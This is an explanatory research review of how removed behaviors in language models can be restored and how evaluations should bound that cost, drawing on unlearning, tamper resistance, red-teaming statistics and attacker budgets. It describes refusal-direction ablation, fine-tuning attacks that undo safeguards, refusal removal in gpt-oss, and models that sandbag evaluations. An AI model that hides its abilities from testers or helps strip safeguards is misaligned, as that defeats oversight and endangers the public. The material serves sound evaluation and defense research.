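Minder and colleagues also tested whether values from pretraining carry over to the assistant by removing every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the omitted articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never cited them. However, the benefit in moral dilemmas depended on post-training conversations that matched the persona.

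### What survives later changes

Minder and colleagues also tried several ways to undo the result. When they deleted the refusal direction from the activations, every version lost its resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with comments lost the most. The early versions still followed the constitution best and chose the fewest risky options, though less reliably than before.

Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. The success rate of one set of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version, and early comments gave no clear protection. The models' values also weakened, but they remained stronger in the early versions than in the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the weakening in values.

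This is more evidence that harmless training can restore compliance with harmful requests, even when the intended character was introduced at the start of pretraining. It supports the third premise of the simulator argument. The method does not affect the first two premises, because the model still learns to predict harmful documents and the people who write them. The intended persona is still one character among many, though it has a better chance of controlling the model's behavior.

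Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. This goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only supervised fine-tuning on small models and leave open what reinforcement learning would do.

### When toxic text helps

The obvious way to keep a bad persona out of a model is to remove the texts in which it appears from the training data. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training on cleaner text made models less toxic without a prompt, but they could still produce toxic text when prompted. The researchers asked whether a model could ever fully forget its toxic pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text before pretraining made a model less able to generate such text, but also less able to recognize it.

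In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a different group, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets. Steering means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, small components within the model's layers, away from toxicity.

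| Intervention | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.40 (2.60) | 49.50 (2.62) |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 (2.62) | 29.07 (2.62) |
| DPO | 38.86 (2.71) | 27.45 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.30 (2.63) | 16.25 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.82 (2.88) | 2.63 (3.23) |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic by default than the clean model, but less toxic after every intervention. Even with weak steering, it had lower toxicity and much lower loss than the clean model had with strong steering. With more than 10% 4chan text in training, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Supervised fine-tuning showed only a small advantage (39.27 against 37.62).

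The proposed explanation concerns how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with other directions in the activations. The entanglement of feature i is

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a vector of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless subject, moving the activations by 10 along the toxicity direction also moves them by 8 along the other. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew.

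The evidence in Olmo-1B is less direct. Simple detectors trained on its attention heads recognized toxic text about one point better on average when the model's training included 25% 4chan text. The models with 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. Adding the same amount of text from another forum instead would show how much the toxicity itself contributed.

In terms of restoration cost, these experiments suppress toxicity rather than remove it. When the steering is turned off, the model trained on 4chan data is again the more toxic of the two. Li and colleagues also tested automatically optimized adversarial prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against that model under strong steering and 46% against the clean one. They don't report testing how much fine-tuning would restore the toxicity after DPO.

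A distinct direction may help attackers as well as developers. Minder and colleagues suggest that better-aligned models may represent harmful behavior more distinctly, which would give an intervention a clearer target. This could explain why deleting the refusal direction reduced jailbreak resistance most in their models with comments, though they did not test the explanation.

### What each approach gives up

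Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model somewhat less able to detect toxicity, which matters to a developer who also wants the model to moderate a forum or notice abuse in its own drafts. Adding toxic text improves detection but makes the model more toxic until something suppresses that behavior, and strong suppression makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers therefore have a reason to accept the simulator argument's fourth premise voluntarily, because the knowledge that lets a model write abuse also helps them recognize and control it.

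Synthetic Persona Pretraining keeps the harmful documents in the training data, and the method seems to depend on them. In a smaller-scale test, models trained on the comments but not trained to predict the harmful documents followed the constitution little better than models trained without comments. The larger models trained on the comments in the final stage lost a little general capability, which may be due to chance or to the persona taking up capacity.

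PACE lowered the general utility of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the persona. Removing apathy from Qwen3.8 27B caused a larger drop, from 70.0 to 58.9. None of PACE's four scores measures whether an edited model can still recognize the persona in someone else's writing, or play characters other than the target and its counterpart.

Fiction is the hardest case. The grading rules for the evil persona exclude dark fiction, so a model could write a convincing murderer and still receive a perfect forgetting score. The developer of the insulting model would welcome that exclusion because she wants the model to write villains. But a user could then paste in his essay and request a scene in which a cruel critic reviews it. If the edited model writes the scene well, a one-sentence request has restored the insults, and if it can't, the developer has lost part of the fiction she wanted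 to keep.

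## What a failed attempt to restore a behavior shows

After PACE, none of the prompts that Li and colleagues tried made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably rude. The tests covered only a limited set of short prompts, so they don't show that the rude persona was gone.

### What a search covers

A failed attempt shows that a particular search, with a given budget and access, did not restore the behavior to a specified level. A successful attempt puts an upper bound on the cost of restoration, but a failed one puts a lower bound on it only if the search covered every intervention below some cost, which is rarely possible.

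People usually want to conclude more than this, and each further conclusion needs its own support.

| Conclusion | Example | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other inputs of the same kind would fail | 520 role prompts failed, so the next one from the same source probably will | Random, independent sampling |
| A better search with the same budget would fail | One 500-step fine-tuning run failed, so every 500-step run would | Knowledge of the settings nobody tried |
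| A larger budget would fail | 500 steps failed, so 5,000 would | Knowledge of how the effect grows with more steps |

Statistics supports only the conclusion about other inputs. A random sample is informative about a population because any member of that population could have been chosen. The sample could not have included a training setting that nobody considered, or a step after training stopped, such as step 501 when the run ended at step 500.

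Even the conclusion about other inputs applies only to inputs of the same kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much test prompts differ from real attacks. But unless there is reason to think two kinds of prompt are alike, a clean result on one puts no limit on the failure rate for the other. The same applies to different kinds of access to the model. Kuo and colleagues used simple attacks other than fine-tuning on models hardened against fine-tuning, and raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

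### The rule of three

Suppose a model insults the user on a fraction p of prompts of some kind. The chance that n independent prompts produce no insult is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if n prompts produce no insult, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this rule, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983.

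AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same rule gives the earlier limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the insulting model.

The 0.57% bound means that if the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. Lower rates can still be worrying. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand will get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

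A bound on a rate is also different from a bound on restoration cost, as the earlier example of a secret three-word password shows.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, a higher harm rate pᵤ and a lower one pₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

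Λ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

The new odds on the higher rate are the earlier odds times Λ. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

Kaur calls the largest shift in belief that one result can produce, within a fixed budget, the evidential ceiling of a test. With a fixed set of prompts, no result favors the lower rate more than a clean one, so 520 prompts cannot do better than 0.77 in this example. Reaching a chosen ratio τ takes

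n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]

clean prompts, or roughly −ln τ/(pᵤ − pₛ).

| Rates compared | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The same 520 prompts therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the argument holds for common failures.

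The right value of τ depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts for the rates in the top row and 92,097 for those in the bottom row.

### Why one failure can be worth thousands of prompts

Fixed prompts give weak evidence about rare behaviors because they would usually fail to elicit the behavior even if it were there. A single failed search is much more informative if the search usually succeeds when the behavior is there.

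Suppose a procedure restores a behavior in 90% of models that still have it and appears to restore it in 10% of models that don't, perhaps because the procedure teaches them the behavior or the grader makes mistakes. The procedure then fails on 10% of models with the behavior and 90% of models without it, so a failure is nine times as likely if the behavior is absent. This is log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of evidence. Starting from even odds, one failure leaves a 10% chance that the behavior is still there. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 responses in which the behavior isn't detected, if it is detected in 0.1% of responses from models that have it and 0.05% of responses from models that don't.

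Even if a procedure has a high success rate on models with the behavior, a failure is strong evidence that the behavior is absent only if the procedure fails much more often on models without it. If the procedure succeeds on 90% of models with the behavior and 85% of models without it, a failure provides less than 0.6 bits of evidence. This could easily happen with tendencies such as insulting people, which are probably easy to teach to any model. If fine-tuning failed to produce such a tendency, the most likely explanation might be that the model is hard to train.

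Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and does not estimate them for any real procedure.

### Attempts that depend on each other

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the others. Suppose 520 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. The standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate. With 153 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

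The attempts in an optimizing search are not independent, because the search uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts one trial. By the same reasoning, the 40 fine-tuning settings that *TamperBench* tried for each model and attack make up one search. Counting them as 40 independent failures would give an upper bound of 7% on the chance that another attempt succeeds, whereas one failed search rules out only success rates above 95%. Five failed searches, each run from scratch, would lower the upper bound to 45%.

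An optimizing search may be a better test than random sampling, since it can find a working intervention that random sampling would almost always miss. But the number of attempts doesn't measure how good the search is.

Repeating a search on the same model may also add less than it seems to. Kaur credits five failed campaigns with 15.85 bits, five times the value of one. That is correct if every campaign has an independent 90% chance of success on any model with the behavior. But the 90% might mean that the procedure always works on nine out of ten such models and never works on the rest. If each model without the behavior likewise produces a false success either every time or never, the first failure is worth 3.17 bits and the next four add nothing.

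### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

Testers can measure how often a search succeeds when the behavior is present by trying it on positive controls, which are models known to have the behavior. The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* can serve this purpose. They did well only when given a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion.

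Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden ability quickly. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject generally unlocked the ability in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

The failures are more useful for interpreting null results, because the ability was certainly there:

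- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left performance far below the hidden level, however many the researchers used.
- The shortfall on code critiques, mentioned earlier, nearly disappeared when the examples came from the strong version of the same model instead of another source. The critiques were probably recoverable all along, and the original examples were just hard for the model to imitate.
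- Reinforcement learning, which needed no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques but did worse in mathematics. The weak model being imitated was so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward.
- Examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked were not very effective.

To interpret a failed search for a hidden ability, a tester needs to know how often the search misses, which can be measured on models known to have the ability. Suppose a tester locks the ability in 20 models and the search unlocks it in 18. The tester also runs the search on 20 models that never had the ability, and it appears to succeed on two. A failure on the model of interest is then about nine times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is hidden, which is about 3.17 bits of evidence for absence. Without these controls, the tester can't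 tell whether the failure is strong evidence or none. Even if the search had unlocked all 20 locked models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 14%.

The controls also have to resemble the target. A password lock may depend on one simple rule inside the network, whereas safety training may suppress a behavior in more complex ways. In an experiment with very small networks, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later. The researchers also made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, so they consider the models poor controls for searches that use only prompts. The models had no defense against fine-tuning either, so a search that unlocks all of them could still fail on a model that has kept the behavior but is hardened against fine-tuning.

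### How a claim of 5,000 steps shrank

Tamper-resistance research shows how this can go wrong in practice. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, one of the defenses that *TamperBench* later tested. TAR starts with a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge and repeatedly simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks on it. At points along each attack, it measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions about hazardous text. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that these predictions stay uncertain after an attack. A second term in the loss protects the model's other abilities.

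Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They report that TAR's developers originally claimed it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the developers' own attacks on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. They ran each 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a different random order each time. The developers had reported that two of the attacks left the model's score on hazardous biology at about chance and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, not far below the model's score of roughly 70% before unlearning. The developers' results were within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate, but each came from a single run of an attack whose results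 vary widely between runs.

Qi and colleagues then looked for a better attack with the same data and number of steps. The model's loss rose sharply in the first few steps, apparently because the first changes to the weights were large enough to damage the model. They therefore increased the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and reduced it afterwards. With these changes, the attack worked consistently. Fine-tuning only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the biology score.

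Even without fine-tuning, an early version of the TAR model went from scoring about chance to more than 45% when the questions appeared in its usual chat format and graders read its full answers.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced some of these results to two mistakes of their own. The data meant to preserve general ability had contained a lot of hazardous material, which explained the weakness to the chat format. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks used only data orders that TAR had already trained against, which made the tests much less independent than they looked. After fixing both problems, they found that resistance was consistent at 500 steps for nearly all attacks but depended on the order of the data at 1,000. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

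Within that limit, TAR seems to be a real improvement. In the revised tests, its biology score after an attack averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, compared with 64.9% for a model protected by RMU. TAR also reduced general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. The average is still a poor guide to the cost of restoring the behavior, because an attacker can use whichever of the 26 attacks works best.

Results at 500 steps did not predict what happened later. In five 1,000-step runs of the same attack, the loss on hazardous text stayed high for 500 steps and then varied considerably from run to run. The plateau also lasted longer when training simulated longer attacks, so a different simulated attack length would have changed when the plateau ended.

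Resistance to familiar attacks was also weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones. Attacks that train on harmless text and then on hazardous text raised the biology score to 58.7% before Tamirisa and colleagues included such attacks in the simulations, and to only 29.7% afterwards. This shows that developers can fix a weakness once they know about it, but the next attacker may exploit one they don't know about.

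RepNoise had similar problems. Its developers' code always presented the data in the same order, and when Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the most successful attack runs at two of three learning rates made the protected model nearly as harmful as the unprotected one. The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), acknowledges this sensitivity in an appendix. At the same learning rate, the defense withstood three passes over the data with one random seed but failed within a single pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for RepNoise with three seeds under the same attack. A competing defense, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5, so a single run could have made either defense look better.

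Other defenses show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who observed that researchers often report defenses that resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other groups test the defenses, the best have so far resisted only several hundred steps.

### Models that underperform on purpose

An attempt to restore a behavior can fail because of its data, settings or luck. It can also fail because the model recognizes that it is being tested and hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Kaur cites work showing that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations. A model that concealed its hazardous knowledge would then look like one that had lost it.

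Sandbagging limits how much evidence repeated tests can provide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model with the behavior would recognize every test and act exactly like a model without it. Clean results could then never provide more than one bit of evidence that the behavior is gone, because a successful sandbagger produces them as often as a model without the behavior does. If the odds were even at the start, the chance that the behavior is still there would stay above one in three after a million clean tests. If the chance of complete concealment were 1%, the limit would be 6.6 bits.

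Positive controls don't solve this problem if they don't conceal their abilities. A search might succeed on 90% of such controls but much less often on a model that does conceal its abilities, so a failure on that model would be weaker evidence that the behavior was removed than the controls suggest.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations helps because it trains the model directly on correct answers rather than relying on the model's own attempts. The password-locked models gave poor answers without the password, but fine-tuning on a few examples was usually enough to restore good ones. Reinforcement learning is less reliable here because it can only reward good answers that the model produces, so it would not work on a model that never produces one. The password experiments also don't cover a model or developer that actively resists fine-tuning.

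### Reporting a null result

Qi and colleagues suggest a useful comparison with safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives, and buyers can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. Evaluators likewise have to report how much effort they put into restoring a behavior, though how much they should put in is a separate question.

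Reports on AI models seldom give the exact counts behind a harm rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge whether the trials were independent.

For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, a report with invented figures might read:

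"We ran five independent searches of 40 fine-tuning runs each. Each run had full access to the weights and used at most 500 steps and 10 million tokens of biology text. No run raised the biology score above 40% while keeping general ability within 10% of its starting value. The same search met both conditions on 18 of 20 models that we had trained to hide their biology knowledge and on 2 of 20 that we had trained without that knowledge."

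## Attacker budgets as the standard for removal

If 500 steps of fine-tuning fail to restore a model's hazardous biology, it is still unclear whether 500 steps was enough to try. That depends on who might want the biology back and what they can afford. By a budget standard, a behavior counts as removed for a particular purpose if restoring it costs more than the relevant actor can spend, or more than getting the same result another way. With R(θ) for the restoration cost, B for the actor's budget and A for the cost of the cheapest alternative, the condition is

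R(θ) > min(B, A).

Suppose an actor with $10,000 could restore a model's knowledge of a laboratory technique for $3,000, but could learn it from another source for $2,000. The actor can afford the restoration but has no reason to pay for it, so the knowledge counts as removed for this purpose. If the other source cost $50,000, the knowledge would not count as removed, because the actor could afford only the restoration.

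An evaluator can apply the standard without finding R(θ) exactly, by using the budget B as effectively as possible to try to restore the behavior. If the attempt succeeds and no alternative takes fewer resources, the behavior has not been removed. If it fails, the reliability of the verdict depends on how well the evaluator searched for ways to restore the behavior.

The comparison with alternatives makes sense only for results that people could get elsewhere. Anyone can write an insult, so A is almost zero for insults, and the insulting model would pass even if the behavior were easy to restore. That is reasonable if a user wants help with a rude letter, but not if a prankster wants a bank's assistant to insult the bank's customers. He needs that particular assistant, so only his budget matters.

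### What a budget contains

An attacker's budget includes money, skill, data, time and access, and the attacker can carry out an intervention only if it fits within all five. A student with a borrowed accelerator (a chip for training and running models) may have enough computing power but not know how to choose a learning rate. The five are not independent, since an attacker with money can hire skilled people and rent faster hardware.

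Actors also differ in what they already know. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to causing harm to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs. An evaluation should then measure which missing rungs the model supplies. Restored biology knowledge might help a trained virologist very little but greatly help someone who has a laboratory and no training.

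Access determines which kinds of intervention are possible at all.

| Access | Available interventions | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat window | Prompts | Prompt length, usage limits, closed accounts |
| Fine-tuning service | Prompts and training examples | The company can screen the data and test the result |
| Published weights | Prompts, any fine-tuning, changes to activations | Hardware, skill and data |

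One company may offer all three levels of access, in which case a single verdict on its models means very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), in November 2025 OpenAI kept the weights of its frontier models private, sold fine-tuning for several smaller or older models, and had published the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, without tamper-resistant safeguards.

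An attacker might also steal private weights. For a closed model with a fine-tuning service, the restoration cost in money is therefore

min(P, F, T + W),

where P is the cost by prompting, F the cost through the service, T the cost of stealing the weights and W the cost of restoring the behavior once the attacker has them. If T is $1 million and W is $100, making the weights a hundred times harder to restore raises the cost of the theft route by only about 1%. For such a model, better security or more resistance to prompts would probably protect the public more.

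### Half a minute of computing

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with suppression during pretraining, the largest DETER model needed 20 times as many medical tokens to recover as a model trained on filtered text, but this still required little compute. Restoring this 1.03-billion-parameter model took 2.09 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern one, would finish in about 32 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the filtered model. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the two restorations would cost about 3 cents and a tenth of a cent. Trying 40 settings on the DETER model would take 21 minutes and cost about a dollar. Data would not be an obstacle either, because 2.09 million tokens is about 260 free articles of 8,000 tokens each.

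A twentyfold gain is therefore negligible here in absolute terms, since it adds only half a minute to an attack. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the budgets are small and that every method they tested failed within them. The experiment was meant to compare methods, and models this small are not themselves the threat. The comparison could matter a great deal if the advantage kept growing with model size.

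Extrapolating DETER's results to a model with 100 billion parameters gave a range of 7 million to 1.5 billion tokens to restore the removed behavior. At the same assumed speed and price, this would take between 3 and 625 hours of accelerator time and cost about $9 to $1,900. The attacker would need several accelerators at once to hold the model, which would shorten the training time without changing the total cost much. Many individuals could afford even the higher figure.

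The cost of training a new model limits how much resistance is useful. Restoring the DETER model took 0.010% as many tokens as its pretraining, so by the same arithmetic, training a similar model from scratch would take about 90 hours and $270. An attacker facing a higher restoration cost could train a new model on medical text instead, so resistance beyond $270 would be wasted on a model of this size. This limit hardly matters for frontier models because they cost so much to train.

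### What developers and regulators ask for

Several developers and authorities already tie testing to what an attacker could do, usually without specifying a budget. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for elicitation comparable to what "a motivated bad actor" would carry out, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation per answer. The Google DeepMind paper considers a cautious rule that testers put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than any likely attacker, but judges it probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It concludes that the right amount of elicitation "remains an open question" because there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

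OpenAI was more specific when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on two questions that correspond closely to B and A. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, given what people could already download.

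In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect harmful data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train an equally good model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it to research biology questions with a web browser. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert level of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

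Refusal was therefore easy to undo within the assumed budget. OpenAI published the weights anyway because the retrained model stayed below the High level and other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The company applied the budget standard to dangerous capability and accepted that the tendency to refuse would not last.

The cybersecurity results show that an attacker's budget should also include repeated attempts at the same problem. Fine-tuning barely helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model could solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 attempts per problem. Someone searching public code for weaknesses could fail that often, but someone breaking into a live system probably could not, because the failed attempts might be detected.

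The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also bases its requirements on what attackers can do. Developers who sign up must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario, and must use state-of-the-art methods even if those actors are less capable. They must also test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks and give testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It requires adequate computing budgets but gives no figure for them. The Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

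For protecting a company against outside groups other than states, the code's glossary assumes about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition concerns attacks on the company, such as theft of its model weights, and the elicitation rules don't refer to it, but it shows that regulators can describe an attacker in concrete terms. If "several months" means three, these attackers would work about three times as long as the 20-day evaluation.

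Companies' own safety frameworks tend to be vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A standard of "more than a malicious actor could afford" is vague in the same way unless it specifies the actor and the budget.

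Some evaluators now report the attacker's cost directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A buyer or regulator can compare this amount with B, which isn't possible with a percentage of refused prompts.

### One restoration can serve everyone

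The standard compares each actor's budget with the full cost of restoration, but only one actor has to pay that cost. Suppose restoring a dangerous capability in an open model costs $1 million. A thousand people with $1,000 each could not afford it individually, but they could all download the new weights if one wealthy group restored the capability and published them. Wallace and colleagues point to several open models that already have public "uncensored" versions, so some people are willing to do this work and share it.

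Sharing also creates a paradox in the condition R(θ) > min(B, A). Once a restored copy is free to download, A falls almost to zero for everyone else, so the original model would pass the test because someone had already defeated its safeguards. To prevent this, A must exclude copies derived from the model itself.

For open weights, B should therefore be the largest budget among people who might restore the behavior and share the result. These people could include companies and hobbyists who mean no harm, and B will often be far more than a lone criminal could spend. This objection is much weaker for closed models. A working prompt can spread as quickly as a file, but the company running the model can block it. A model trained through a fine-tuning service stays on the machines of the company, which can switch it off.

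### Why a verdict needs a date

Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so a restoration that is unaffordable this year may not be next year. If the cost halves every h years, it falls from R to a budget B after

h × log₂(R/B) years.

If the cost of restoration halved every year, an actor with $50,000 could afford a $1 million restoration after 4.3 years. The initial cost in this example is 20 times the actor's budget, and DETER's advantage over filtering is also a factor of 20. At that rate of decline, making restoration 20 times as expensive would delay an attacker by 4.3 years, whatever the starting price.

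An attacker's costs can also drop suddenly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand (2024), who improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by letting it use tools and reason step by step. A developer who had tested the model without those methods would have underestimated its abilities and found out only after release.

A useful verdict would therefore specify a period as well as an actor, for example "beyond the reach of a group with $50,000 until the end of 2028". The EU code goes partway by requiring developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies regularly update their assumptions about cyber attackers. Updating is enough for a closed model,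 because its owner can add safeguards or withdraw it. Published weights remain available after the verdict expires, so the first assessment has to cover the whole period in which the model might be dangerous.

Alternatives also get cheaper, so by the time an attacker can afford to restore an old model, a newer one may provide the same help for less. The old model then adds little risk. But judging each release only against the best available model can hide a large total increase. If each new open model scores three points above the previous best, each release looks minor, but ten of them add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. One remedy is to measure A against a fixed reference point, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

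### When data are the obstacle

Measuring an attack only in accelerator hours assumes that the attacker has training data, which may be false for the most dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues had reinforcement learning methods that few attackers could match, yet they list their small and incomplete training data as a limit on their results. Some of their biology datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have, and their hacking data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

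For such subjects, keeping one good dataset private might hinder attackers more than making fine-tuning take ten times as much compute. Money is also a poor measure of an attacker's budget, because a criminal group with $5 million might be able to rent any hardware it needed and still fail to recruit a virologist.

However, the data an attacker needs can become cheaper to obtain. Someone who has paid for a dataset can publish it. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, was published, and Wallace and colleagues then used its biology and chemistry questions as training material. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, so experts did not have to write each practice problem. Estimates of data cost therefore need a date, as estimates of compute do, and must account for data that other AI models could generate.

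### Restoration without an attacker

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. When a behavior returns by accident, no one wanted it back, so A has no meaning, and B can't be the amount someone is willing to spend on restoring it.

Ordinary use can set the budget instead of an attacker. If most customers train on fewer than 10,000 examples of their own data, a developer who tests harmless fine-tuning before release should use about 10,000 examples of several common kinds. She should also use the settings customers normally choose, since they don't search for the worst ones. Because many customers will fine-tune the model, she needs to measure how often the behavior returns. If each customer's training has an independent 0.3% chance of bringing back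 the insults, there is a 95% chance that they return for at least one of 1,000 customers.

A model can pass this test and fail the malicious one, as He and colleagues' experiments with cheating suggest. Conversely, a defense might screen out every harmful example at a fine-tuning service but not prevent any damage from recipes. One budget cannot cover both cases, so the developer has to report a result for each.

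### Full removal and fixed step counts

At least two standards are simpler than an attacker budget. Full removal requires a savings ratio of about 1 or more. A fixed step count requires the model to resist an agreed number of fine-tuning steps, such as 500. A model can meet one of the three standards and fail another, as these cases show. In the last column, the attacker has no way to get the result with fewer resources.

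| Model | Full removal | Resists 500 steps | Beyond a $10,000 budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model whose insults return after ten examples | May pass, if teaching insults also takes about ten | Fails | Fails |
| Largest DETER model | Passes, with a ratio of 20 | Fails after about 51 steps | Fails, at about 3 cents |
| Closed model that keeps hazardous knowledge but resists every affordable prompt | Fails | Fails if someone tests the weights | Passes while the weights stay private |

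Using full removal as the standard avoids having to guess who the attackers are. A fall in the price of computing also leaves the savings ratio unchanged, because it lowers the costs of restoring a behavior and first teaching it by the same proportion. For knowledge, the standard protects well against accidental restoration, since a model that lacks a set of facts won't recover them by training on mathematics problems. Its weakness is that first teaching may cost little, as it does for insults and for everything in a small model. A developer whose users can only send prompts would also have to do needless work to meet it.

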